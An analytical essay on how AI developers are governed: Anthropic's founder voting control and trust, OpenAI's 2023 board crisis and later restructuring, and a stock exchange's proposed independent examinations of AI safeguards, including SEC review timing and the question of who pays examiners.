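The voting power of Anthropic's founders far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion among the seven of them. Anthropic put half as many shares into a public benefit fund and valued it at about 5% of the company, so the founders together own around 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which they can do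 without losing any of their Class F votes.

Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If there is no majority, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. A deadlock is more likely once one founder leaves, because the other six could divide evenly, and the public would then decide. The Class F share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. It has no fixed end date, although the Council of Institutional Investors demanded one even for LTSE's slower and weaker system of tenure voting.

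Whether anyone can override the trust matters as much as its powers. In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise over time. The lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance presented this as a safeguard for investors in what they called a "modest experiment". In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

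The founders' new voting power makes it much harder for outside investors to get their way alone, so investors may have lost much of their power over the trust. But Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees, whom the trust oversees, can together overrule it. The trust gains power only as the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone.

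Anthropic defends this arrangement by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted by Wise). That is plausible for now, since they started the company for the sake of that mission. But Ries argues that a company shouldn't depend on its leaders' values, and Anthropic will partly depend on its founders' values as long as they control the general vote.

### OpenAI's board crisis

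Critics who doubt that such structures can withstand pressure usually point to OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had supported LTSE's 2018 rules. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It had the legal right to dismiss him, and its members did not depend on investors for their seats. But most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

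The crisis shows that directors with full legal control can lose to a chief executive whom the staff and investors support, because a board can't run an AI company if the researchers leave. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so the crisis doesn't show a board trying and failing to stop a dangerous product.

Following Ries's theory, one could reply that OpenAI had the structure but not the shared ethos, because its staff sided with Altman rather than with the board. On this view, Anthropic is safer because its employees believe in its mission. This may be partly right, but it makes the trust less important. If the staff share the trustees' view of the mission, the trust will seldom need to use its powers. If they side with the founders against the trustees, they will form the same kind of alliance that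 defeated OpenAI's board, and Mowshowitz's reading suggests that they could lawfully overrule the trust by voting.

Supporters of legal safeguards can also point to OpenAI's later restructuring. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. On paper, OpenAI's structure is closer to Ries's example of Novo Nordisk than Anthropic's is, and the foundation has more power over the board than Anthropic's trust does.

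Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The head of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. One expert told Fortune that if the structure got in the way of an IPO, it wouldn't be surprising for OpenAI to ask to change the agreement.

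The replies and safeguards all concern who controls a company, but financial gravity also comes from its spending commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly seven times what it raised in November from the flotation and a private sale of shares to business partners. Even if the trust had chosen every director, a board that held back a profitable model would still have to meet those commitments. Competition adds to the pressure. Kreps asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will "start to rethink some of those guardrails" as they face Chinese rivals whose models refuse fewer requests.

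## What would the exchange's proposed AI safety standards require?

The AI safety standards LTSE has filed with the SEC would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting. The examination could show whether a company under commercial pressure had let its safeguards weaken. Traders Magazine published the exchange's announcement on 1 December 2026, twelve days after Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq.

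If the SEC approves the standards, they will apply to few companies at first. LTSE can set conditions only for companies that list on it, and none of the three now listed develops frontier models, the most capable AI systems. If the standards apply to every listed company, the first examinations will cover things like the AI features in Asana's software. If they apply only to AI developers, or to companies that opt in, there may be no company to examine until a new one lists.

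### From publishing a policy to checking it

LTSE describes its existing principles as a framework for policies that reflect "how you want to be viewed by the world". Each company writes its own policies and the exchange's staff review them under Rule 14.425, but no outsider has to test them.

Companies left to describe their own AI risks tend to write little of substance. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports said anything substantive about it. Only seven of all the reports disclosed any harm from AI. The classifier's labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers, so the 4.3% is a rough figure, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the tenfold gap between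 the two 2025 figures.

An examination could take several forms. When accountants examine a company's statement, they test the evidence behind it and give an opinion on whether it is accurate. Bank supervisors can also order a bank to fix what they find, but they keep most of their findings confidential. LTSE's plan for public reporting is closer to the accountants' practice, but a full account of the examiners' findings would be far more useful to the public than a one-page certificate.

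The standards cover safeguards as well as policies, so reading documents shouldn't be enough. If a company says its model refuses to help people make weapons, examiners can check whether the filter the company describes would cover the dangerous requests. They can also send the model such requests and see how it responds. The second check is harder and more expensive, but unlike the first, it would catch a filter that doesn't work.

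Examiners also need something to measure a company against. If they use the company's own policy, they may reward vagueness. Suppose one company promises to review suspicious accounts within 24 hours and manages it three times out of four, while another promises to review them "promptly" and takes a week. The first has broken its promise and the second arguably hasn't, although the first is safer.

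*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US policy, would solve this with a common hazard scale. The US sorts nuclear facilities into categories, each with its own required safeguards, but has nothing similar for AI. Under the framework, federal agencies would publish AI hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Without such a scale, LTSE would have to write its own criteria, borrow someone else's, or let examiners rely on each company's promises.

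### A year under the standards

Suppose a listed company sells an AI model that helps chemists design new compounds. It publishes a policy promising to test every new version's ability to help make chemical weapons before release, and to have an employee review each suspicious account within 24 hours. If LTSE only required the company to publish the policy, its staff could stop after checking that the policy covered the right subjects.

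In June a competitor brings out a better model. The company releases its own new version early, three weeks before finishing the weapons tests. In October the examiners compare the test records with the release date and notice the gap. They pick 80 suspicious accounts at random and find that 20 waited more than a day for a review. They also try 200 times to get forbidden instructions out of the model and succeed twice. In December customers and shareholders read about all of this in a public report.

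The outcome depends on the penalties. If LTSE treated these failures as it treats a faulty policy today, the company would get time to correct them. It could hire more reviewers or change its promise from 24 hours to 72, though next year's examiners could point out the weaker promise. But nobody could undo the early release, which the examination found four months after customers began using the model.

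### How and when the SEC will decide

A new listing condition like this one would ordinarily need the SEC's approval. Once the SEC publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, it has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved.

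LTSE's earlier filings suggest how long this might take. The exchange filed Rule 14.425 on 25 June 2019, the Federal Register (2019) published the notice on 12 July, and the SEC approved the rule in August. A 2024 proposal to move to a new trading platform went more slowly. According to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Designation* (2024), the SEC published the proposal on 28 May and extended its review on 11 July, a day before the first deadline, although it had received no comments. PolicyRisk's *LTSE Freebies Get Extra SEC Scrutiny Time* (2026) reports that the SEC also took extra time to review the free services LTSE offers listed companies.

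The AI standards are more unusual than either of those, so an extension seems likely. If the SEC published them on 15 December 2026, the first deadline would be 29 January 2027 and the last possible deadline would be 12 August 2027.

The SEC has to decide whether the standards are consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, not whether they are a good idea. Under the Act, exchange rules should protect investors and the public interest. The Act also bars an exchange from using its powers to regulate matters unrelated to the Act's purposes.

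One listing rule has already failed that second condition. Nasdaq required companies to publish board diversity figures and to explain why if they fell short of a target. The SEC approved the rule in 2021, but a federal appeals court threw out the approval in December 2024 by nine votes to eight. The majority held that a disclosure rule is not closely enough connected to the Act's purposes just because some investors want the information.

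An opponent could say much the same about AI safety, since most of the people a dangerous model might hurt own no shares in the company that made it. LTSE's best reply would be that shareholders are at risk too, because a serious accident could bring lawsuits, government bans and a collapse in sales. This argument is stronger than Nasdaq's because the link between a failed safeguard and a loss to investors is easier to show. The SEC approved LTSE's existing stakeholder policies, which cover diversity and the environment, but it did so five years before the court's decision.

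### Voluntary examiners at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies already give outside assessors access without a listing rule requiring it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

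People who work inside a company all year can raise a problem while there is still time to fix it. At the chemistry company, they might have objected to the June release before it happened. An annual examination would probably find fewer problems and find them later.

A company can't quietly drop a listing condition. If it refused an examination required by LTSE, it would have to break a published rule or leave the exchange, and investors would see either. A voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it, and the company has a say in what the assessors may look at. A listing condition could also cover companies that would never have invited METR to assess them. LTSE could accept a resident team's report as the annual examination, which would spare a company like Anthropic from paying for the same work twice.

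### Companies can list elsewhere

A company that dislikes the standards can avoid them by listing on another exchange. Exchanges compete partly by offering companies more freedom, whereas LTSE is trying to win listings by adding a duty. Advisor Perspectives' *Texas Stock Exchange Sets IPO Rules to Challenge NYSE and Nasdaq* (2026) describes a rival that plans to make it easier for companies to issue shares with extra votes and to pay for acquisitions in stock.

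An extra examination is compatible with LTSE's campaign for half-yearly financial reports, because a yearly report on safeguards doesn't create a quarterly profit target. But a finance chief may see the examination as just another reporting cost.

Some companies might still choose to be examined, to give customers and investors better evidence of their safeguards than a speech can. At Anthropic's Nasdaq debut, Dario Amodei said that the company had had "an obsession with safety and public benefit" from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any chief executive can say this, but a company with poor safeguards would find it much harder to pass a strict examination. If the examination were lenient, careless companies would pass too, and customers and investors would learn little from the result.

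### Who pays the examiners?

Examiners who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

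LTSE could copy this design by choosing the examiners itself and paying them from a fund that all covered companies contribute to. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model's safeguards, so repeat checks would resolve fewer disputes, but they would still discourage examiners from ignoring obvious failures. Random assignment would be difficult with so few companies and qualified examiners. METR has traditionally refused payment from the AI companies it evaluates, which removes the financial conflict but leaves it dependent on donors.

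In *Incorruptible*, Ries recommends disinterested overseers, which suggests that examiners should be paid independently. An examiner hoping for a renewed contract has a conflict of interest. LTSE has a similar conflict because it needs listings.

### Can securities rules make AI safer?

Few of the SEC's lawyers, accountants and economists could judge the quality of a test for dangerous AI abilities, but LTSE's standards wouldn't require them to, because the examiners would do the technical work. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using securities disclosure for AI risks, with cybersecurity as the model. Since 2023 the SEC has required public companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and to describe each year how they manage such risks. The SEC can enforce those duties without expertise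 in cybersecurity. LTSE's staff would have a harder job than the SEC's, because they would have to decide whether a bad report from the examiners justified a penalty.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) raises a more serious objection, though the article isn't about LTSE. It argues that a company shouldn't disclose a risk of catastrophe and then sell shares before any public authority can evaluate that risk or stop deployment. LTSE's examination would help with the evaluation, at least for companies that joined, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

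A standards body with more power than the exchange may be coming. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, predicted that the industry and the government would settle on a similar body, and argued that its success would depend on the details of its design.

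One of those details is whether companies have to join. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels is usually out of business. LTSE's heaviest penalty is delisting, and a delisted company that is also listed on the NYSE could keep selling the same model much as before.
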